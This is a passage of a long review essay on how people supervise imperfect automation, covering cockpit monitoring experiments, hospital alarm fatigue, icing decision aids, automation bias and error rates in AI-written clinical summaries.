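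For equipment that fails once in 10,000 hours and gives the same ten seconds' notice, a supervisor would have to look 3.6 million times for every failure caught. That might be worthwhile for an aircraft engine, but it would be odd to demand it of someone with other duties, and an alarm would be a better solution.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied a more developed cost model to data from the same kind of flight simulation. In that model, too, the best checking strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. People whose automation had constant, high reliability checked less efficiently than others, but their checking became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made it less efficient. This is evidence against the idea that trust steadily erodes checking, although people who start out checking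 badly can improve and still check too little at the end.

The 1993 experiment cannot show how often participants should have checked the gauges. The Navy report mentions no penalty for missing a fault, and the instructions directed participants' attention to the other two tasks, so those who rarely looked at the gauges were partly doing as they were told.

However, rational checking does not explain the whole pattern. People whose monitor always missed seven faults per block had more to gain from looking than people whose monitor missed four or five on average, yet the first group caught a smaller share. The instructions were the same for everyone, and no strategy based only on the number of failures would produce that result. Consistent behaviour by a machine therefore seems to make people less watchful, even when the machine is consistently poor. It is fair to call this difference complacency,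 as long as the word isn't used to judge individuals.

### More automation and harder takeovers

The engine monitor either worked or did not, but designers can also choose how much of a task to automate. Christopher Wickens and colleagues have proposed that a higher degree of automation improves performance while everything works and worsens it when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They consider the degree of automation higher when the machine takes over more of the work, or when it goes beyond interpreting information to choosing and carrying out actions.

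In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the main evidence for this, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Onnasch led in 2014. For each experiment, Onnasch's team ranked the systems from least to most automated, ranked people's results from lowest to highest, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is +1 when more automation always goes with a higher score and −1 when it always goes with a lower one.

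| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the expected direction, although the one for workload falls just short of statistical significance. They are a poor measure of how large the effects are, because the researchers counted every statistically significant difference equally, whatever its size, and treated the rest as ties. An average of −0.34 means that people tended to do worse when they took over from more automated systems, but it doesn't show how much slower they were or how many more errors they made.

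The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared a system for interpreting information with one that also chose or carried out actions. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that people who must be ready to take over should keep some part in choosing what to do. This advice is sensible and agrees with Bainbridge's point that people come to understand a plant by acting on it. But the −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, had worked on both.

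Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning, already sceptical of such predictions, share the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex technological systems are fundamentally different from simple ones, so results from simple tasks do not carry over to complex ones.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) tested the lumberjack effect on professionals. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, using a computerised procedure system that either left the work to them or automated it to one of three degrees. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. More automation neither reduced workload nor harmed the crews' performance when something failed.

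Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the study had not really tested their claim. Their prediction concerns an aid that stops or gives wrong guidance, but in the study a valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close while the procedure system kept working. They would expect a working aid to help a crew with a stuck valve, or at least do no harm. The study also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance at failure.

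The two sides also disagree about what the crews' awareness scores mean. Jamieson and Skraaning measured whether operators knew which plant readings were important at a given moment. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They also note that each condition had only eight crews, which may be too few to reveal a difference, and that crews rated themselves as feeling further out of the loop with more automation.

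The objection about the valve is the most damaging. It leaves the nuclear study as evidence only that experienced crews can cope with a plant fault while a computer carries out much of the procedure. That is useful to a power company, but the company would also want to know how those crews manage when the computer skips a step, which the study did not test. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis included few realistic studies of professionals, and they regard the strength of the effect in real workplaces as an open question.

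### Failures in training and turns at the controls

Varying the monitor's reliability kept people alert in the 1993 study, but it would not be sensible to degrade a real engine monitor for ten minutes out of every twenty. It is safer to expose people to failures in training, where a missed fault harms no one, and to keep the working equipment as reliable as possible.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether people check an aid's diagnoses more thoroughly after experiencing its mistakes. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process plant with a computer aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do about them. During training, some participants met cases in which the aid was wrong, while the others were only told that it might be. The researchers recorded how much of the available information each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis.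 People who had experienced the aid's mistakes checked significantly more, though still not everything they needed to. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least.

This result qualifies Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias. Experience of failure reduced the risk more than a warning did, but did not remove it. The warning in the engine experiment that the monitor was not completely reliable seems to have been similarly weak.

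Another remedy is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used the same three cockpit tasks over three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges by hand for ten minutes before the automatic monitor resumed. A second group did so only if their detection had been poor so far. Other participants had the automatic monitor throughout. Everyone missed most of the monitor's failures during the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, the first two groups caught significantly more of them.

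In a separate experiment in the 1992 Navy report, Parasuraman and colleagues tested whether people perform worse just after an automated task is handed back to them. They switched one task between manual and automatic control in ten-minute blocks. People did no worse after the automation than before it. But they later reported noticing only some of the deliberate oddities that appeared while a task was automated: half of those in the steering, 40% in the gauges and a quarter in the fuel system. The researchers did not ask about the oddities after every block, so people may have noticed some of the others and forgotten them.

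All of these participants had practised the manual task within the previous hour or two. Ten minutes of manual work may restore the attention of someone who still knows the task, but it is much less likely to restore a skill she has not used for years.

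## False alarms on hospital patient monitors

Hospital bedside monitors mostly fail by sounding an alarm when nothing is wrong, whereas the engine monitor in the cockpit experiments failed by staying silent. A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or the software detects an abnormal rhythm. A nurse who hears it has to decide whether to leave another patient to check.

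### A month of alarms in San Francisco

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The 461 patients generated 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That came to 187 audible alarms a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

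Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms against the stored traces, and judged 88.8% of them false.

| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers without pumping) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 88% |
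| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (50 to 100 beats a minute from the lower chambers) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow rhythm from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 97% |

A single patient accounted for 5,725 of these alarms. Even if every one of those was false, about 80% of the others were too.

The false alarms came more often from software misreading a good signal than from bad electrical contact. Only 9% came with a poor signal. The software receives seven views of the heart's electrical activity, called leads, and a beat that looks faint in one may be obvious in another. In 91% of the false asystole alarms, at least one lead plainly showed a heartbeat. Movement can also produce what looks like a lethal rhythm in six leads while the seventh looks normal, as probably happened when one patient was brushing their teeth.

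Monitor settings caused many of the remaining alarms. Only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker mode switched on. One patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the hospital's standard limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit or turned off the repeated rhythm alarm, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

An alarm can also be correct and still require no response from the nurse. The monitors correctly reported ventricular tachycardia 168 times, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes reached 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Hospital researchers therefore count "non-actionable" alarms, which include false alarms and true ones that need no response.

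The San Francisco figures are more than a decade old, but later counts are similar. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* (2023) found about 41 monitor alarms per occupied bed-hour, of which staff acted on 5%. The San Francisco count was 53 per monitored hour. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A 2026 review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reports that 72% to 99% of alarms were non-actionable in earlier studies and up to 94% in recent syntheses. These studies count alarms in different ways, so they are not good evidence of a trend.

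### Why a good detector still cries wolf

Better software would remove some false alarms, but most alarms would still be false because real emergencies are so rare, as with the strict and lenient detectors compared earlier. For example, if a monitor makes 100,000 checks, with a real emergency at one check in every thousand, and catches 95% of the emergencies, it raises only 95 true alarms.

| | False alarms on 5% of normal checks | False alarms on 0.5% of normal checks |
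|---|---|---|
| Real emergencies | 100 | 100 |
| Emergencies caught | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | about 500 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.9% | 16% |

In general, if p is the share of checks with an emergency, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are real = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F].

Because p is so small, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Catching every emergency instead of 95% of them would raise that share only from 1.87% to 1.96%. When the monitor gives no alarm, it is almost always right. With the 5% false-alarm rate, it gives no alarm on 94,910 checks and misses an emergency on five of them.

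The hospital could get the lower false-alarm rate by making the monitor stricter, but in the bell-curve model the hit rate would drop from 95% to 76%. To keep the hit rate at 95%, engineers would have to raise the monitor's sensitivity, d′, from about 3.3 to 4.2.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

People who have heard many false alarms respond to later alarms more slowly or not at all. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described this cry-wolf effect in 1984. Nurses hear alarms steadily, so they have plenty of opportunity to learn how often the alarms are false.

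Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, which is called probability matching. The others responded to all the alarms or none. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation behind this work, reports that the alarm's urgency and the difficulty of the main task also modestly changed response rates.

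Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are real and she responds to a random 75% of them, she makes the right choice 62.5% of the time. If she responded to all of them, she would be right 75% of the time.

Missing an emergency and answering a false alarm are very unequal errors for a nurse. With the first monitor in the table, false alarms outnumber real ones by about 53 to 1, so going to every alarm is worthwhile if a missed emergency is more than 53 times as bad as a wasted trip. That is clearly true of a stopped heart, but may not be true of a brief dip in oxygen. Answering every audible alarm in San Francisco, at one minute each, would also have taken more than three hours of nursing time per patient per day.

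A nurse can usually check an alarm by looking at the patient or the trace, which Bliss's account of matching leaves out. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how much this matters in four experiments with 256 students. The students ran a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered supplies using mental arithmetic and supervised an automatic quality check. In every condition, the alarm system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of sound ones. Only the fault rate varied, so the share of alarms that were real ranged from 10% to 90%.

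In the first experiment, the students could not check an alarm before responding. When only 10% of alarms were real, they came to respond to an average of about 16% of all alarms. Individual students varied widely, though the average looks like matching. Of the 35 students whose alarms were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to some, and three responded to practically all.

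The second experiment let students inspect the container, which took about eight seconds. Students then ignored almost no alarms. Even those whose alarms were 90% false checked most of them, and they made the right decision on 98%. The checking reduced their output on the arithmetic task, where students with mostly unreliable alarms completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. The third experiment nearly doubled the time needed for a check, but this made little difference.

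The fourth experiment kept the quick check but gave students an extra task, and the cry-wolf effect returned. Three of the 12 students whose alarms were 90% false ignored more than nine in ten of them. So people may keep responding despite a high rate of false alarms, as long as checking is easy and they have time for it. Intensive-care nurses often have a way to check alarms but are too busy to use it.

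### Compliance and reliance

A nurse depends on a monitor's silence as well as its alarms. In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students do a visual detection task, modelled on production control, aided by a warning light whose quality varied. They partly adjusted to its quality, but kept responding to a worthless warning throughout, and found it hardest to ignore when the display combined it with the information they were judging. Meyer took the results to suggest that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, compliance with its alerts and reliance on its silence. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* develops this distinction further.

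If compliance and reliance are independent, false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses should reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who steered with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third had an aid that caught all 40 of these failures but gave 32 false alarms. The last group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Both imperfect aids were therefore right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

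The results for misses matched the theory's prediction. Students with the miss-prone aid steered worse than those with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. When their aid sounded, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect aid.

False alarms harmed performance more. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert. They also steered worse while the aid was silent, although silence always meant that the gauge was fine. They detected failures less well than students with no aid (d′ of 2.0 against 3.0).

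Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is so noticeable that it lowers trust in the whole device, whereas a person may never learn of a miss. But the false-alarm group also heard 72 alerts and the miss group only eight, so the interruptions themselves may have disrupted the steering. Manzey and colleagues did not find that false alarms lowered trust in the whole device. In their first experiment, students relied on the green light whenever it was right at least 86% of the time, however many of the alarms were false. Their experiments were not designed to look for this effect, and Dixon's groups had only eight people each, so the question is still open. Either way, a designer who accepts extra false alarms to be safe is probably underestimating the harm they do.

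### When an aid is worse than none

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon tried to find how unreliable an aid can be before it stops helping. They collected 35 comparisons between people working with and without an aid, and scored each by whether the aid made performance significantly better, significantly worse or neither. A line fitted to the scores against reliability crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.77. Designers could conclude that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is likely to do more harm than good.

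Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, redid the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They used effect sizes instead of statistical significance and dropped studies without a proper comparison. Their crossing point was close, at 0.65, but the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72. Only two of their 12 studies, both from the same research group, showed any harm from an aid, and without those two there would have been no crossing point to estimate.

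The reliability measure is a bigger problem for hospitals because it counts the times an aid correctly stays silent. It is the share of all occasions on which the aid is right. The first monitor in the table is 95% reliable, far above the threshold, although 98% of its alarms are false. A monitor that never sounded would be 99.9% reliable. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the aircraft software, which passed their threshold when they counted a large set of correct silences and failed it when they counted none. They found no dependable relation between the share of alerts that were real and how much an aid helped, so the literature offers no replacement threshold based on that share.

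People can also make poor use of an aid above the threshold. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people worked with an aid that had a d′ of 3 (about 93% correct on a balanced task). They used its advice so inefficiently that they did worse than mathematical models of good cooperation predicted, and they were much less efficient than pairs of people working together. The 70% figure is best treated as a rough warning about very poor aids.

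### Slower nurses and harmed patients

Alarm fatigue means responding to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after exposure to many that needed no action. Laboratory experiments make it plausible, but their results may not apply to nurses, because the students in these experiments lose only a few points for a mistake, whereas a nurse knows that a patient could die.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, used video to look for alarm fatigue in a children's hospital. Nurses recently exposed to more non-actionable alarms responded more slowly. This fits alarm fatigue, but a very sick patient can also set off more alarms and keep the nurse busier, and the two explanations are hard to separate in an observational study.

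In 2017, Bonafide's team published a larger study, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*. According to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review, it covered 551 hours of care by 38 nurses for 100 children. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes.

Nurses did not treat all alarms alike. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* gives a response time of 1.2 minutes, rather than ten, when the alarm was for a lethal rhythm. The researchers thought nurses were using rules of thumb to judge which alarms might be life-threatening, which seems sensible when one alarm in 235 matters. Response time also grew by 15% with each hour of the shift. If that increase compounds, response time roughly triples over eight hours, which no rule for sorting alarms would justify. Bonafide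 and colleagues suspected that years of useless alarms might matter more than the previous hour or two, but a study of this length cannot test that.

The evidence of harm comes mainly from investigations of deaths. In 2010 a patient at a US medical centre had a cardiac arrest after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing. Drew and colleagues recount that federal investigators concluded alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death. Bonafide and colleagues note that in 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in the serious alarm-related incidents it had reviewed.

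These accident investigations show that ignored alarms can kill, but they cannot establish how often. Staff may also miss an alarm because they are with another patient or the unit is short-staffed. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that nobody has measured how strongly the number of alarms affects alarm fatigue, and that researchers do not agree on how to measure it. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a German survey of 70 nurses, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. The survey could easily have missed a difference because it was small and relied on self-reports.

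### Reducing the alarms

The simplest remedy is to delay the alarm, because most alarm conditions end by themselves. Welch's analysis of stored data, cited by Drew and colleagues, found that lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds could cut alarms by 70%, but it did not examine what happened to patients. For the San Francisco patients with true ventricular tachycardia, a 10-second delay would have removed 85% of the alarms and kept all 12 life-threatening ones. A 30-second delay would also have kept all 12, in principle, but each patient would have been in cardiac arrest for half a minute before anyone heard an alarm. Any delay also postpones the real alarms, so the acceptable length depends on how quickly the condition kills.

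Tailoring limits to the patient helps most when one patient sets off very many alarms. For the patient with 211 alarms an hour, a nurse could have raised the heart-rate limit from 130 to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message. But if the limit stayed at 150 after treatment had brought the heart rate down, the alarm would miss a rise to 140, which would then be a warning sign. Drew and colleagues proposed that the monitor suggest a new limit and later suggest restoring the old one.

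Hospitals can also change the default alarm settings for all patients. A San Francisco hospital made accelerated ventricular rhythm a silent message because guidelines call for no treatment. The change should eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, though that is only about 1% of the total. Another hospital's improvement project instead gave the same rhythm its loudest alarm, to make sure that staff looked.

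Teaching nurses to handle alarms has had a smaller measured effect. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before the hospital introduced a manual and 46.9% afterward. For more than half of alarms, nurses still silenced the alarm, responded late or did not respond.

Graded alarms give the nurse more information than a single sound. The San Francisco monitors already used three beeps for a crisis, two for a warning, one for an advisory and silent text for the rest. These grades reflect how serious the condition would be if the alarm were true. A likelihood alarm instead indicates how likely the alarm is to be true, and Manzey and colleagues report that such alarms improve decisions when people cannot check for themselves.

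Grading alarms by the strength of the evidence moves the missed emergencies into the lower grade. Suppose the monitor with 5% false alarms gives a high-grade alarm only when the evidence passes the stricter threshold. It would give high-grade alarms for 76 of the 100 emergencies, along with about 500 false ones. Low-grade alarms would cover another 19 emergencies, but only one in 240 of them would be real. A busy nurse would soon stop responding to low-grade alarms and would then miss those 19 emergencies.

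Software filters are designed to raise sensitivity instead. A simple one, suggested by the asystole figures, would check every lead for a beat before reporting that the heart has stopped. But a filter that accepts very small signals as beats can count activity in the upper chambers as a heartbeat after the lower chambers have stopped pumping, and so suppress the alarm for a real arrest. The US standard for cardiac monitors sets a minimum signal size for this reason. Manufacturers often choose a minimum about three times as high, which protects against that error but produces more false alarms.

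Machine-learning systems combine many measurements, and some try to predict an emergency hours ahead. A fair comparison of alarm systems has to hold either the number of alarms or the hit rate constant. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026) allows its model and older scoring systems the same number of alarms per bed-day, then compares how many of the warning periods before an arrest each one flags. However, it counts at most one alarm per eight-hour block, so a device that repeated its alert within a block would interrupt nurses more often than the published alarm rate.

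*From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) proposes that staff agree on a limit for alerts before anyone trains the model. In its example, a 20-bed unit scores each patient six times a day. If 5% of scores trigger an alert and one alert in five is real, staff get six alerts a day, and about five need no action. Staff might instead accept at most two alerts a day, with at least one in three real. At exactly that limit, the system would find about 240 real problems a year, so a unit with 400 would need another way to notice the other 160.

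## Summaries and recommendations in the in-flight icing experiment

A bedside monitor reduces a patient's readings to a sound, which the nurse can check against the trace. Other supervisors receive a diagnosis, a recommended action or a written summary that software has produced from data they may never look at. Some condensing is unavoidable, because nobody could read every measurement from an aircraft or every page of a hospital record. But a supervisor who sees only the conclusion has little to check it against.

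Ice on an aircraft is hard to diagnose. If it stalls the wing, meaning that the wing loses much of its lift, the pilot has to lower the nose and add power. If it stalls the tailplane, the small wing at the back that balances the aircraft, the pilot has to pull back on the controls and raise the flaps. A wrong diagnosis is dangerous because each response makes the other kind of stall worse.

*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey answered by 386 regional-airline pilots. Of these, 93% detected ice mainly by looking for it, although the tail may be out of sight. Bragg's team was designing a system that would instead infer the effect of ice from changes in how the aircraft flew, and had to decide how to present the result to pilots.

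Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared two kinds of decision aid for in-flight icing. Twenty-seven commercial pilots, in three groups of nine, each flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. One group had no aid, the second had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the third had a command display that showed what to do about it. The aid was right 70% of the time. The simulator also moved and reproduced the shaking of the airframe or controls that ice can cause, so pilots had some evidence of icing apart from the aid.

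| | Stall frequency |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Aid, when its information was accurate | 18% |
| Aid, when its information was inaccurate | 89% |

Pilots performed better with either display than with no aid when the display was right, but worse when it was wrong. Wrong information was particularly harmful with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

If these rates apply across all approaches, pilots with an aid that is right 70% of the time would stall in about 39% of them (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), compared with 30% without one. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the unaided stall rate, well above the 70% that Wickens and Dixon later proposed as a rule of thumb. Even 83% may be too low, because pilots who trust a better aid more might stall even more often when it is wrong.

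Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays are safer in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg's paper, which Sarter co-wrote, allows an exception for emergencies such as a stall, where responding immediately may be worth the risk of responding wrongly. That exception makes sense only for a very accurate aid, since a wrong command can turn a recoverable stall into a crash.

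### How a conclusion displaces the evidence

A pilot can check a display that reads "tail ice", because with tail ice she should feel the shaking more in the controls than in the airframe. If the display reads "pull back, raise flaps" instead, she has to infer the diagnosis from the action before she can check it, close to the ground and with little time. She can follow the command without working out the diagnosis, but she then loses her best chance to notice that it is wrong.

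Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar difference in 2007 in a simulated military command task. Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of people's decisions more when the aid recommended a decision than when it only organised the information. The meta-analysis by Onnasch's team also found that breakdowns did more harm when automation went beyond interpreting information.

The missing evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because the pilots in the simulator could still feel the aircraft shaking. Experiments on automation bias show more directly that people will follow an aid even when contrary evidence is on the same screen. Researchers call missing a problem because the aid did not flag it an omission error, and following the aid's wrong instruction a commission error.

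Skitka's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and their position on a map. They had to press particular buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or they passed certain points on the map. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. It failed to announce six events out of 100 and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students with the aid knew it could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

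| | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent when it should have spoken up | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

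Yet the aid improved the overall score, because it was right far more often than it was wrong. By the same calculation as for the icing displays, it would have neither raised nor lowered the score at a reliability of about 80%. The calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, which is reasonable for a laboratory game but not for an aircraft. The aid did not improve the students' steering or make the work feel any easier.

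Students made fewer errors of both kinds if they thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often. Those who checked the gauges would have caught more of the aid's mistakes and thought worse of it as a result, so this doesn't show that distrust prevented errors. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map.

Skitka's team then tried several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. The second member of each pair helped to monitor the display while doing multiplication problems. Neither a second person nor adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions reduced omission or commission errors. Students who had only learned that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those whose training explained omission and commission errors followed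 2.59, about a third fewer, but they made no fewer omission errors. Students probably find it easier to remember to check an instruction that has just appeared than to look for an event without a prompt.

Pilots make these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Making some pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of what the researchers had told them checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

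### Making a summary checkable

Keeping the raw data in view helps only if people use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image had a suggested rating beside it, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

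| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the whole image every time. Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these cases right. The effect might be smaller in a clinic, because suggestions that are wrong in 30% of cases would soon lose credibility, and radiologists know that real patients depend on them.

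A system can also show how confident it is in each conclusion. A pilot who knows that an aid is right 70% of the time still can't tell whether the current warning is wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches with an icing aid. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others had a continually updated reading of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working. This may be the most useful result, because a pilot who does so can recover from a wrong diagnosis.

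A confidence reading helps only if it tends to be lower when the system is wrong, and a crude one may not help at all. In one experiment, labels showed only whether an aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. People relied on the aid less when it was less confident, but the labels did not make them more accurate overall. Showing people more of the information behind the advice made their decisions both more accurate and faster.

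Bragg and colleagues also proposed a trend display showing how the icing had developed over time. If the display shows ice building up for ten minutes, the pilot can compare it with the airspeed over the same period, whereas she can do much less with the word "severe". It would probably also help to show what to expect if the diagnosis is wrong, for instance that shaking in the airframe points to the wing. Neither icing experiment tested that idea, but it would give a busy pilot one specific thing to check, unlike the general instruction to verify.

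### AI-written summaries of records

Language models now condense medical records and conversations into prose. For example, an AI scribe drafts the clinical note from a recording of a consultation, and the doctor is supposed to check it before signing. A colleague who reads the note later, unlike the doctor, has no memory of the consultation to check it against.

The drafts are mostly accurate, which makes the remaining errors hard to catch. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes, which found invented content in 1.47% of them and an omission rate of 3.45%. These errors add up over a whole note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31.3% of 565 notes from three commercial scribes contained at least one verified failure.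 Two of the three products documented physical examinations for telephone consultations.

Omissions are a particular problem for a reader who has only the summary, because a note that leaves out an allergy can read perfectly well, while an invented examination is visible and may arouse suspicion. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. Most comments were positive, but the physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than invented content. One invention could have affected treatment, because a summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when it was recorded as "moderate".

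Very few controlled studies measure how well people catch such errors, and most are small and medical. Fox and colleagues collect the published detection rates. In a study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewing notes found only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and did about equally well on omissions and other errors. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside the summary found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words in reports found 61.8% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. Their task was easier, because a missing word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but the 50.4% rate suggests that access to the source is only a partial safeguard.

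In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked values that an AI had extracted from tables in companies' greenhouse-gas reports. They could see the original table and either accept each value or flag it as wrong. When participants also had to correct the values they flagged, they accepted more wrong ones. An organisation should expect its reviewers to accept more errors if reporting an error takes more work than approving it.

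A fair test of an AI summary would compare it with what the supervisor would otherwise use, which is often a colleague's summary. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025) did this with simulated primary-care records. Clinicians rated the AI's summary higher in 25 of 70 cases and found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. So a hospital could have AI write the summaries instead of its doctors without obviously increasing the number of errors. The study did not measure whether either kind of summary led to better decisions, and reviewers may have missed errors in both.

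Software can help by pointing to what a summary leaves out. *CARE* (2026) describes a small randomised study in which three clinicians reviewed AI summaries, sometimes with flags marking possible omissions and inventions. All three covered more of the omissions with the flags. This measure is generous because it counts an omission as covered if the software flagged it, whether or not the clinician agreed. The clinicians also highlighted more true omissions themselves when they had the flags, which is better evidence of an improvement. Nobody scored the clinicians' final summaries.

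*OmitEHR* (2026) tested a similar tool on 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. For each summary, two clinicians reviewed the ten omissions the tool ranked most likely. On average, both clinicians confirmed 2.84 of the ten, and at least one confirmed 5.64. Part of that gap must come from disagreement about what a summary should include, so even a perfect detector would produce flags that some doctors considered useless.

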